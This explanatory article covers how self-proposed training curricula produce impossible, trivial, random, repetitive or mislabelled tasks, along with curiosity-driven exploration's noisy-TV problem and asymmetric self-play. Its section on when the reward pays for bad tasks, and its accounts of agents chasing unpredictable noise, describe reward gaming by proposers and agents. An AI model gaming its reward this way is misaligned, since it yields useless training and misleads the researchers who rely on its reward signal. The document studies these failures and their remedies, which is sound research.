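# How self-proposed training curricula produce impossible, trivial and repetitive tasks

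## How a system that sets its own tasks works, and how it fails

A self-proposed curriculum is a stream of training tasks that an AI system writes for itself as it learns. One part of the system, the proposer, invents a task. Another part, the solver, attempts it, and the result trains both. The two may be separate models or a single model given different instructions for each role. Language model researchers usually call this self-play, which *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines as training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents.

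The term "self-play" comes from board games. When a chess program plays against itself, the rules ensure that every position is legal and every game has a result. A proposer that writes mathematics problems has no such rules, so it can write a problem with no answer or write the same problem repeatedly.

### Why not keep using human tasks

The first reason to have a system set its own tasks is that human-made training data may run short. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the work of building large, high-quality problem sets may soon become unsustainable, and that a system more capable than people might learn little from tasks that people can write. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) also starts from this shortage, and argues that most of the good human-made data is already nearly used up.

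A fixed set of problems, however large, also becomes less useful as the solver improves. The solver gets more of the problems right on every attempt, and those problems stop teaching it anything. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe for training language models to reason, reports that the number of such problems rises throughout training, so each batch contains fewer useful ones. It discards problems that the solver always or never solves and draws others until the batch is full, which works as long as enough useful problems remain. The hardest problems, which the solver never solves, may stay out of reach for the whole run. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a fixed set also can't expose a weakness in an area that its compilers left out.

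A proposer could in principle fix all of this, by writing problems at the right difficulty today and harder ones next week.

### One round of the loop

Suppose the tasks are number puzzles, such as finding the smallest positive whole number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 and remainder 3 when divided by 7. (The answer is 17.) One round of training then goes as follows.

1. The proposer reads a prompt, often with a few earlier puzzles in it as examples, and writes a new puzzle.
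2. A program checks that the puzzle is valid and, where it can, works out the answer, here by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. It discards whatever fails the check. A filter that decides which proposed tasks enter the training data is a gate.
3. The solver attempts the puzzle several times, say eight. Its answers involve some chance, so the attempts differ.
4. The program compares each answer with 17 and gives it a 1 or a 0. The share of attempts that succeed is the solve rate, written p.
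5. A learning algorithm adjusts the solver so that its successful attempts become more likely, and adjusts the proposer so that the puzzles that earned it a high reward become more likely.

The next round begins with both parts slightly changed. Most systems in which a language model improves by training on problems it sets itself fit this pattern, according to *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026).

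The solver's reward is easy to define because its answer is either right or wrong, but the proposer's is harder. A checker can establish that a solution is correct, but, as *CompassPlay* (2026) stresses, it can't establish how much the solver would gain from training on the task. Designers would like to reward the proposer for the solver's later improvement. They can measure this directly by training a copy of the solver on the new tasks and testing it, but that takes a lot of compute. Most therefore use a substitute, usually some function of the solve rate, which step 4 already produces. The substitute is crude because two puzzles with the same solve rate can exercise quite different skills.

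### Learning from reward

Both parts use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. The learner observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Its return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first the policy switches the heater on or off at random, but after many episodes it turns the heater on when the room is cold.

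When a language model answers a puzzle, the prompt is the state, the whole answer counts as one action, and a single reward arrives at the end, so the return equals the reward. The two differ for an agent that walks through a maze, because its return builds up over many steps.

A raw reward says little until one knows what to expect. A correct answer to a puzzle that the solver always gets right is no news. Learning algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, and an older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network about as large as the first to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has since become the standard choice for training of this kind. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

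score of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts at a puzzle succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The algorithm then makes the two successful answers more likely and the six failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average. The gradient, the direction in which the algorithm would adjust the solver, is then zero, so the system uses compute on eight attempts without changing the solver.

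| Correct attempts out of 8 | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt | Strength of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the formula used in the last column. If k of G attempts succeed, the update points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, with strength √(k(G−k))/G. This strength is zero when all attempts succeed or all fail, and largest when half succeed.

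They also give the chance that a group's attempts all succeed or all fail, which is p^G + (1−p)^G. If the solver gets a puzzle right half the time, this happens in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts. If it gets the puzzle right one time in twenty, this happens in about two groups out of three, nearly always because all eight attempts fail. This makes it hard to reward a proposer by solve rate, because eight failures out of eight may mean that a puzzle is impossible, or only that it is hard and would have been worth keeping.

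The vanishing gradient comes from subtracting the group's average, not from reinforcement learning itself. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) examines a variant that gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. A group of eight failures then still pushes the solver away from the answers it tried. This can help with a hard puzzle but not with an impossible one, because there is no right answer to move towards and the pushes cancel out over many groups.

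### Five ways for a task to be useless

Impossible tasks are the clearest case. One example is to find the smallest positive whole number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 and remainder 2 when divided by 6. No such number exists, because the first condition requires an odd number and the second an even one. A validity check based only on the wording will accept the puzzle. All eight attempts will then fail, so the gradient will be zero.

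Trivial tasks waste as much effort as impossible ones. "Find the smallest positive whole number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2" has the answer 1, and all eight attempts succeed. Whether a task is trivial depends on the solver. The puzzle about 5 and 7 may be suitably hard at the start of training and trivial a few hundred rounds later, so a proposer that keeps setting tasks of the same difficulty will end up setting trivial ones.

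Tasks with random outcomes are harder to spot. Suppose the proposer asks the solver to call a coin toss, and the checker tosses a fair coin after every attempt. About half the attempts succeed, and this even mix of successes and failures makes the update strongest. But luck alone decided which answers earned the reward, so the update moves the solver in an arbitrary direction. No amount of learning can remove this uncertainty, so the solve rate stays near half. A system that judges tasks by solve rate alone will therefore keep rating the coin toss as ideal in difficulty.

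Repetitive tasks are each fine on their own. After the puzzle about 5 and 7, the proposer writes one about the smallest number of eggs a baker can have if 2 are left over when she packs them in fives and 3 are left over when she packs them in sevens. It is the same puzzle, and the answer is 17 again. The proposer then rewrites it with marbles, and then with soldiers in rows. A filter that compares wording finds little overlap. The solver becomes very good at remainders but gets no practice in geometry. Researchers call this narrowing to a few recurring patterns "diversity collapse".

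Wrong labels do the most direct damage. Suppose no program can compute the answer, so the system treats the solver's most common answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. Five of the eight attempts give 52, which satisfies both conditions about 5 and 7 but is not the smallest number that does. The other three give 17, the correct answer. The system marks the five as right and the three as wrong, which trains the solver away from the correct answer. The recorded solve rate of five in eight looks normal. A proposer that supplies its own answers can do the same harm by making an arithmetic error. Such errors recur in *The Token Games* (2026), a contest in which language models set one another programming puzzles and must include a solution.

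Some of these failures do more harm than others. A few impossible or trivial tasks in a batch mostly just waste computing time, although learning stalls if they fill the batch. Random tasks add noise. The solver does learn from repeated tasks, but less each time. Wrong labels train the solver on false answers, and under majority voting, a solver that has already learned the mistake produces the next round's labels.

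### When the reward pays for bad tasks

Some bad tasks are accidents. Models make arithmetic mistakes, and Yu and colleagues note that even without a faulty reward, models tend towards clean, familiar problems like those in their original training data. A more persistent cause is reward gaming, in which the proposer earns its reward with tasks that do not help the solver improve. This does not require intent. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so if useless tasks earn a reward, the proposer produces more of them.

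Any of the five failures can arise this way, depending on what the reward measures. A proposer rewarded only when the solver does badly is a minimax adversary, and it earns the most by setting impossible puzzles. Yang and colleagues expect this rule to end in unsolvable noise, and the opposite rule, rewarding the solver's successes, to end in trivial tasks. Rewarding failure also favours wrong labels, because a solver that correctly answers 17 still fails if the answer key is wrong. Giving the highest reward to tasks solved half the time removes the attraction of impossible and trivial tasks, but it also gives the highest reward to predicting a coin toss, which the solver gets right half the time by guessing. If the fiftieth puzzle about remainders earns as much as the first, the proposer also has no incentive to change topic. Mishra argues that a proposer with only a difficulty target will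 settle on a few familiar types of problem that reliably earn reward.

More subtly, the proposer can reach the desired difficulty by piling up conditions until the solver loses track, which makes a puzzle hard without making it instructive. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) attributes the plateaus in long self-play runs to such artificially complex problems. Rewarding the proposer for tasks that are similar, as training material, to a good reference problem encourages it to copy the reference and change the names, a shortcut that *CompassPlay* had to block. These failures follow Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops tracking its goal once something optimises for it. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) warns that any learned stand-in for the real goal is open to this problem.

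### The remedies

Designers have answered with seven kinds of rule. Each closes off some of the five failures and leaves others open.

- Proof of solvability: the proposer must first complete the task itself, or supply a solution that passes a check.
- Regret: the proposer earns the gap between the best possible policy's return and the solver's, which is zero for an impossible task because even the best policy fails.
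- Learnability: the proposer earns most for tasks that the solver manages some of the time, in the simplest version p(1−p), which is zero at both extremes.
- Learning progress: the reward follows how much the learner improves over time, so a coin toss soon earns nothing.
- Novelty rewards: a task earns more the less it resembles earlier ones.
- Gates: a filter keeps bad tasks out of the training data, whatever reward the proposer received for them.
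- External anchors: human-written problems, documents or a program interpreter tie the tasks or their answers to something that the loop did not produce.

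## The noisy TV: curious agents that seek out randomness

Agents chose their own training material long before language models wrote puzzles. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes agents in which a controller chooses actions and a world model predicts what the agent will observe next. The controller is an early proposer and the world model is the solver, because each action sets the world model the task of predicting the outcome.

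Most earlier agents gathered data for their world models by acting at random, which wastes time on situations that the model already predicts well. In his first design, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, the controller's reward was the world model's prediction error:

reward = size of the gap between the predicted and the actual observation

The controller's reward was supposed to shrink along with the world model's prediction error. The controller would return to a badly predicted situation until the model learned to predict it, then get "bored" and move on. Until then, it would act as a minimax adversary to the model, seeking out the errors that the model was trained to reduce.

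This works only if every error eventually shrinks. Where part of the world is random, the model goes on making errors there, and the controller goes on collecting reward for them although the model cannot improve. Schmidhuber's 1991 design therefore paid for improvement. An extra module estimated how reliable the model's predictions were in each situation, and the controller's reward was the change in that estimate after each observation. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the simplest version of this idea as follows:

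reward = error before the update − error after the update, on the same observation

Schmidhuber tested the 1991 design in a small artificial world with 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent moved at random. He compared the design only with random movement, so the test does not show how much better the new reward was than the old one. He also noted that the principle applies to any system that must select its own training examples.

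### Error that learning removes and error that stays

Suppose an agent can watch either of two lamps. A fair coin decides whether the first lamp is on or off, while the second alternates. The agent's model predicts the lamp's next state as a number between 0 and 1, and its error is the squared difference between that number and the outcome, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. The best prediction for the coin lamp is 0.5, which misses by 0.5 every time, so the error stays at 0.25. The model may also start at 0.5 for the alternating lamp, but it soon learns the pattern and its error falls.

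| Visit | Coin lamp: error | Coin lamp: progress | Alternating lamp: error | Alternating lamp: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | none yet | 0.25 | none yet |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over 100 visits, an agent rewarded for prediction error receives 25 for watching the coin lamp and 0.35 for watching the alternating lamp. An agent rewarded for reducing that error receives nothing for the coin lamp and a total of 0.25 for the alternating lamp, which is all the error it could remove.

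The general form of this split comes from statistics. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use it to define what a curious agent should look for:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the scatter of outcomes around their average, and no model can reduce it. Bias is the gap between that average and the model's average prediction over many possible training histories. Variance is how much the model's prediction depends on its particular training history, and it shrinks with experience. A curious agent should look for high variance, but it observes only the total error, which combines all three.

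Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove a matching result for surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what then happened. For an ideal learner,

expected surprisal = information gain + remaining entropy

Information gain is how much the learner finds out about the rules of the environment from an observation. The remaining entropy is the uncertainty that someone who knew all the rules would still have about the observation. Once the learner knows that a coin is fair, each toss has one bit of entropy but provides no information gain.

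### A television in a maze

Researchers revived prediction-error curiosity with deep learning, and it worked well in many video games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments on curiosity alone, without showing them the score. Their better version collected more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. They suggest this is because game designers lay out levels so that players see new things as they make progress.

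The researchers had not seen randomness trap their agents in these games, so they built a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms to provoke the problem. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn its view 15 degrees to either side, or do nothing. The maze's only reward was 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. With a curiosity bonus, they typically learned to reach it every time.

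The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which changed the channel at random. The world model couldn't predict the next picture, so the agent could earn curiosity reward without going anywhere. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training. Even with a perfect world model, the expected reward would equal the entropy of the next picture, so the agent would still seek out whatever was most random. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes similar behavior in agents that could fire a weapon. It counters this by measuring novelty as the number of steps between views, so the view after a shot, which is only one step from the view before it, does not count as new.

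Ordinary games can also contain noisy TVs. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues found one in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores rooms full of traps. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, so at the edge of a room the model could not predict whether one more step would take the agent across. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no curiosity bonus averaged 2,497.

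A high score can also hide an agent's attraction to randomness. In Bank Heist, the player drives through mazes robbing banks, which move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that a curious agent kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions were also hard to predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze.

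### Four remedies and the noise that defeats each

One remedy is to predict only the things that the agent can affect. A network learns to work out, from the observations before and after an action, which action the agent took. For this it needs only details that depend on the action, so its internal features, written φ, tend to leave out things such as leaves blowing in the wind. The world model then predicts these features instead of the whole picture:

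reward = ‖φ(next observation) − predicted φ‖²

These inverse dynamics features protect against noise that the agent cannot influence. They do not protect against a television that the agent controls with a remote, like the one in the maze. A changed picture reveals that the agent pressed the button, so training encourages the features to encode the picture. The features may also omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

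Random network distillation, from the second 2018 study by Burda and colleagues, stops predicting the future altogether. It starts with a neural network f whose weights are random and never change. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce f's output for each observation x that the agent meets:

reward = ‖predictor(x) − f(x)‖²

The output of f is always the same for a given picture, so the predictor doesn't have to predict anything random. Its error is large for unfamiliar pictures and shrinks as it trains on similar ones, so the error measures novelty. Adding this error to the agent's reward as a bonus raised the average score in Montezuma's Revenge to 8,152, above the human average of 4,753.

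A curious agent soon stops getting reward from a television with ten channels, because its predictor has trained on all ten pictures, but it keeps getting reward if the pictures are always new. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in Mario and Space Invaders an action that replaced the screen with a photograph from a large collection, and agents using random network distillation kept choosing it. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two further weaknesses of the method: the random network needs suitable starting weights, and the reward fades as the predictor gets better at matching the random network in general.

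Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it. Their world model has two outputs, a prediction of the next observation and an estimate of the variance around it. In simplified form, training minimises

squared error ÷ (2 × estimated variance) + (λ/2) × log(estimated variance)

A higher variance estimate makes the first term smaller and the second larger, so it pays off only where the errors stay large. The setting λ controls how readily the model attributes errors to noise. The agent's reward, averaged over all parts of the observation, is then

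reward = squared error − η × estimated variance

where η sets how much of the estimate to subtract. For the coin lamp, with η at 1, this gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In grid mazes with four and six rooms, a television that the agent could switch on greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary curious agent visited, and barely affected this one. In Mario and Space Invaders it beat both inverse dynamics features and random network distillation when the television was present, though both did better without it.

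The variance estimate is reliable only in situations like those in the training data, and a curious agent spends much of its time in unfamiliar ones. New noise therefore still earns a reward until the estimate becomes accurate for it.

The fourth remedy returns to learning progress but measures it separately for each kind of situation. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, explain why a single running error rate misleads a robot with several activities. Suppose its predictions have an average error of 0.6 when it grips objects and 0.1 when it turns its head. Switching from gripping to head-turning lowers the error by 0.5, which looks like great progress even though the robot has learned nothing. Rewarding the robot for lowering its error would therefore teach it to keep switching.

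Their system divides the robot's possible situations and actions into regions, and splits a region in two when it has collected enough examples. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors, from which the system computes

learning progress = average error some visits ago − average error now

Each average typically covers about 25 visits to the region, and the two averages are about 15 visits apart. Static produces almost no reward under this measure because its average error stays level. A physical robot on a baby's play mat first spent time on things that were easy to learn, then moved on to harder ones, and avoided situations where it could learn nothing. Noise that changes in strength can still distort the measure. If a television's static slowly weakens, the error falls just as it would if the robot were learning.

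### Why learning progress is hard to measure

Learning progress is a small difference between two noisy quantities. Suppose a lamp is on 70% of the time at random, and the model already predicts 0.7. Its squared error is 0.09 when the lamp is on and 0.49 when it is off, so the error can rise or fall by 0.40 between two visits without any learning. Averaging over blocks of 25 visits reduces the typical difference between blocks to about 0.05. On a task that the model learns slowly, the error might fall steadily from 0.25 to 0 over 1,000 visits, which is only about 0.006 per block. If the errors on this task fluctuate as much as the lamp's, the typical fluctuation between blocks is about eight times as large as the progress.

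Longer averages help, but they delay the reward. In this example, each block must contain about 100 visits before the progress is as large as the fluctuations, so the agent needs 200 visits to estimate its progress even roughly. Until then, a skill that improves only after long practice looks like noise, and the agent may abandon it.

Training on an outcome nearly always improves the prediction of that same outcome, even if it was random. So although comparing errors on a single observation, before and after the model trains on it, seems to avoid the wait, it can register progress when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for the coin lamp, the lamp comes on, and the update moves the prediction to 0.55. The error on that observation falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. The next toss may move the prediction back, and that also registers as progress. Oudeyer and colleagues point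 out that the one-observation method works only for slow learners and fails for a model that memorises each example.

An agent can also be rewarded for relearning what it has forgotten. When a neural network trains on one activity, it often gets worse at others. Suppose the error on the alternating lamp falls to 0, then rises to 0.15 while the agent trains on something else. When the agent returns to the lamp, it can earn that 0.15 again by relearning, and it can repeat this indefinitely. Oudeyer and colleagues give each region its own predictor partly to prevent such forgetting. Bhaskara and Wang object that both of Schmidhuber's rewards depend only on the current observation, so neither accounts for what the network forgets as it learns.

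The standard definition also requires a lot of computation, because the system must update the world model and test it again at every step. Elmoznino and colleagues examined a method that needs less computation, using a sequence model that improves its predictions from what it has read so far without changing its weights. They proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of these predictions equals the information gain, on average, in every environment. A good approximation is possible in a narrower class of environments, where each outcome depends on the agent's action and the hidden rules but not on the current state.

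### Recent tests in deep agents

Several groups have recently tried to make learning progress practical for agents with large neural networks. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, introduce Learning Progress Monitoring. Alongside the world model, they train a second network to predict how large the error of the previous version of the world model would have been in a given situation. The reward is

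reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

Both terms use errors that the system recorded before the model trained on those observations, so the agent gets no reward for memorising a random outcome. Taking the expected value also smooths the first term. Hou and colleagues prove that without this smoothing the reward can be negative even while the model is learning. Their proof assumes simple bell-shaped noise. Some fluctuation remains because the second term still comes from a single observation.

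The first test used pairs of handwritten digits, some predictable and some random. The reward for both kinds fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The variance-subtraction method took about 400 steps, and until then it gave different rewards for the two kinds.

A second test used Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must build up momentum to climb a hill. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and returned random observations. The table shows the share of 100 zones that each agent visited, averaged over five runs. The ensemble method in the fourth row trains several world models and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree.

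| Reward | Zones visited without noise | Zones visited with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Variance subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

Inverse dynamics features did worst, as expected when the agent itself triggers the noise. Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least performance, but it was well behind the best methods without noise. Its lead over the ensemble under noise is uncertain because its results varied by about 15 percentage points between runs.

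In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 states, Learning Progress Monitoring reached 1,434 with a wall of flickering pixels and 1,340 with a noise-producing action, the most of any method in both cases. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did slightly better. In Space Invaders, adding a noise action reduced Learning Progress Monitoring's score by 3.9%, while the method that had scored highest without noise lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, Learning Progress Monitoring made meaningful progress within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

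Bhaskara and Wang take a different route, in which a second network, the critic, learns how much error will remain in each situation once the world model has finished learning:

reward = current error − predicted final error

The reward is the same as Schmidhuber's first if the predicted final error is always zero, and the same as the simple version of his second if the predicted final error is the error just after one update. A learned estimate of the final error can become accurate before the world model does, because judging how hard an outcome is to predict is easier than predicting it. The critic also subtracts errors that a better model could remove but this one cannot, which steers the agent away from tasks it cannot learn. In a grid world with both learnable and random parts, this method trained a more accurate model in less time than prediction error, visit counts or random network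 distillation. The grid world was deliberately small, and the comparison did not include ensembles. Active World Model Learning, which *Learning to See through Action* (2026) summarises, avoids the extra network by comparing the current model's error with that of a slowly updated copy.

Learning progress can also guide the choice of whole tasks. An agent with thousands of possible goals cannot practise each one often enough to measure its progress, and earlier methods either scaled poorly or needed experts to sort the goals into categories. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), a language model agent predicts its own progress on goals written in words, using similarities in meaning to generalise from one goal to related ones. The agent used these predictions to guide its curriculum and mastered every goal in a large set. A gradient-alignment reward from 2026 is also designed to favour learnable material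 over noise, for a model that writes its own training programs.

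## Robots that set goals by reaching them first

A proposer that sets goals for another agent can waste that agent's time on goals nobody can reach, much as a curious agent can waste its own time on a lamp nobody can predict. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) rules out unreachable goals by requiring the proposer to reach each goal first.

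The method trains two policies, a proposer called Alice and a solver called Bob, which take turns controlling the same body, such as a figure in a maze or a simulated worm. Alice acts for a while and then chooses a stop action, which hands control to Bob. In the "repeat" version of the game, the simulator resets the world and Bob must reach the state in which Alice stopped. In the "reverse" version, Bob starts where Alice stopped and must restore the state in which she started. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* traces today's language model proposers back to this work and to Goal GAN, a rival method from the same year.

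### What Alice earns

Both rewards depend on time:

Bob's reward = −γ × Bob's steps

Alice's reward = γ × max(0, Bob's steps − Alice's steps)

The constant γ keeps these rewards on the same scale as any other rewards in training. Alice and Bob share a fixed number of steps, and if Bob fails, his count is set to the number of steps Alice left unused.

One experiment used a limit of 80 steps and a γ of 0.1, in a maze with a light switch, a wall with a door, and a key switch that opened the door. Suppose Alice and Bob play the repeat version in this maze before Bob has learned what the key switch does.

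| What Alice does | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to a nearby square | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Opens the door and walks through | 10 | 70 (fails) | 6 |
| Does the same with many detours | 30 | 50 (fails) | 2 |
| Fails to open the door and stops in front of it | 20 | 5 | 0 |

Alice earns nothing for the trivial goal in the first row because Bob reaches it as fast as she did. She earns the most in the second row because she quickly reached a state that Bob could not. In the last row, Alice never got to the far side of the wall, so Bob's goal is the square where she stopped, which he can easily reach. This version cannot produce an impossible goal because Alice has to reach a state before it can become Bob's goal.

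Subtracting Alice's own steps controls the difficulty. When Bob fails, she earns 0.1 × (80 − 2 × her steps), which falls to zero at 40 steps. Her best choice is therefore the quickest goal that Bob cannot yet reach, which tends to be just beyond his current ability. The subtraction also removes her reward for goals that the guarantee doesn't cover. If she takes 50 steps, she earns nothing, and Bob has only 30 left, which may be too few even for a perfect player.

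Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that Bob ends up knowing the fastest route between any two states if the world has finitely many states and no randomness, and episodes can start anywhere. They assume that neither player can do better unless the other changes. Alice must then be earning nothing, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than she was and could improve. If Bob were still slow on some task, Alice could not be setting it, or he could improve by learning it. But then she could earn a reward by setting that task and taking the fastest route herself, which contradicts the assumption.

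In the maze, Alice's tasks became harder as Bob learned. She touched no objects at first, then one, and later two and three. When Alice moved at random, she never touched more than one. With practice from self-play, Bob learned a separate task, reaching a flag behind the door, much faster than he did by training on that task alone. In Mountain Car, the method did about as well as the leading exploration methods of the time. These comparisons count only the attempts at the final task and leave out the self-play steps, which made up 75% of all steps in one experiment with the swimming worm.

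The benefit also depended on whether Alice's goals made Bob practice the skill he needed for the flag task, which always began in the dark. When most self-play episodes began with the light on, the repeat version did poorly because Bob seldom had to find the switch. The reverse version did well because Alice often turned the light off and Bob had to turn it back on.

### A robot arm with objects on a table

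Sukhbaatar and colleagues used self-play to speed up learning of a known task. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI later trained a robot policy with self-play alone, in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021). Alice and Bob had identical simulated arms and tables. Alice had 100 steps to rearrange one or two blocks, or 250 steps in a larger version with up to ten varied objects. Bob then started from the same initial arrangement and had to reproduce her final one, with every object within 4 centimetres and about 11 degrees of its target. Alice set up to five goals per episode, each building on the last.

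Two checks came before Bob's turn. If Alice had moved nothing, Bob could have won without acting, so the episode ended. It also ended if an object had fallen off the table. Otherwise Alice's reward depended on Bob's result and on whether all the objects lay where the robot could see and reach them:

| Alice's goal | Bob succeeds | Bob fails |
|---|---|---|
| All objects within the area | 1 | 6 |
| Some object outside the area | −2 | 3 |

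Bob earned 1 point for each object it put in place, lost that point if it moved the object away again, and earned 5 more when all the objects were in place.

This Alice is a minimax adversary, but she cannot earn her reward with impossible goals because she has to build every arrangement herself. Her reward no longer favours goals that are only slightly too hard, however, so Bob may face goals far beyond him. Plappert and colleagues dealt with these by having him imitate her. Whenever Bob failed, they treated Alice's actions as a demonstration of how to reach the goal and added an imitation term to his training:

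Bob's loss = reinforcement learning loss + 0.5 × imitation loss

The researchers left out demonstrations of goals that Bob had reached, because Alice often arrives at an arrangement accidentally and clumsily. They also limited how far each update could push Bob towards copying her actions.

The researchers tested Bob on four hand-designed block tasks that they had kept out of Bob's training: pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking. Bob learned all four. Policies trained directly on these tasks did much worse. Without a curriculum, they made no progress. With a hand-made curriculum that started with nearby targets and gradually moved them further away, a policy learned only to push and flip a single block. Combining all the hand-made curricula still did not produce a policy that could lift or stack.

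Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered:

| Part removed | Effect on the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Alice | Bob failed at all of them |
| Limit on imitation updates | Slightly slower lifting and stacking, some instability |
| Filter on demonstrations | Unstable learning of flipping |
| Five goals per episode (one instead) | Much slower and less stable learning |

Ensuring that every goal was solvable was therefore not enough. Bob may never reach one of Alice's goals by trial and error, and then his reward gives him little to learn from. Plappert and colleagues also tried the original time-based reward, and the results were very similar. Both versions used imitation, so the comparison doesn't show whether the original reward could have made up for a lack of imitation.

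Trained with more objects and far more computing power, a single policy could set a table, arrange chess pieces and solve a simple tangram, all with objects it had not seen in training. It still struggled to trap rolling balls, nest curved pieces into a rainbow and stack more than three blocks.

### Goals of intermediate difficulty

Goal GAN does without a demonstration. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a goal as a point that the agent must reach, such as a position in a maze, and train a neural network to produce such points. Each round has three steps:

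1. The agent practises a batch of goals, and the system labels a goal as suitable if its solve rate lies between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to recognise suitable goals, and the generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator accepts.
3. The generator supplies two thirds of the next batch. The rest are earlier goals, which keep the agent from forgetting, and the system stores a goal only if it is some distance from those already stored.

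Most random goals would be out of reach at the start, so the first goals are places that the untrained agent happened to visit.

Each solve rate comes from at most four attempts, so in practice the thresholds keep any goal with at least one success and one failure. *DAPO* later applied the same test to mathematics problems. The test often misclassifies goals near the thresholds. For example, if a goal's true solve rate is 0.1, the robot fails all four attempts about 66% of the time, and the system then labels the goal too hard.

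In a maze with a four-legged robot, only about 20% of the goals were suitable at any time, but that was enough to learn from. In a simpler maze with several paths, the agent's average success over all reachable positions rose from 1.4% to 98% in 100 rounds. A version that trained the generator on every attempted goal, suitable or not, did worse in the four-legged robot tests. Choosing goals by learning progress worked about as well as choosing them by the solve rate band, but needed extra attempts to measure it.

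Florensa and colleagues also adapted asymmetric self-play to the four-legged robot, but the robot learned more slowly with it than with Goal GAN. Their graphs leave out Alice's practice, which took about as many attempts as Bob's, so the true gap was wider than they show.

A generator can still propose a point inside a wall. The discriminator learns to reject such points, but only after the agent has repeatedly failed to reach them. In *It Takes Four to Tango*, Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022) made many goals impossible by adding a coordinate that the robot could not control. Goal GAN's success rate fell more than that of their own method, which trains two generators and two learners. They left asymmetric self-play out of this test because its goals are always states that Alice has reached.

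### What the guarantee requires

Alice can show that Bob's goal is reachable only if they both act in the same environment and start from the same state. Plappert and colleagues therefore had to train in a simulator, because nobody can reset a real table exactly after every turn. The reverse version, in which Bob undoes what Alice did, needs no reset, but her actions must be reversible. If undoing a task takes far longer than doing it, Alice can keep earning rewards for that task even when Bob plays perfectly.

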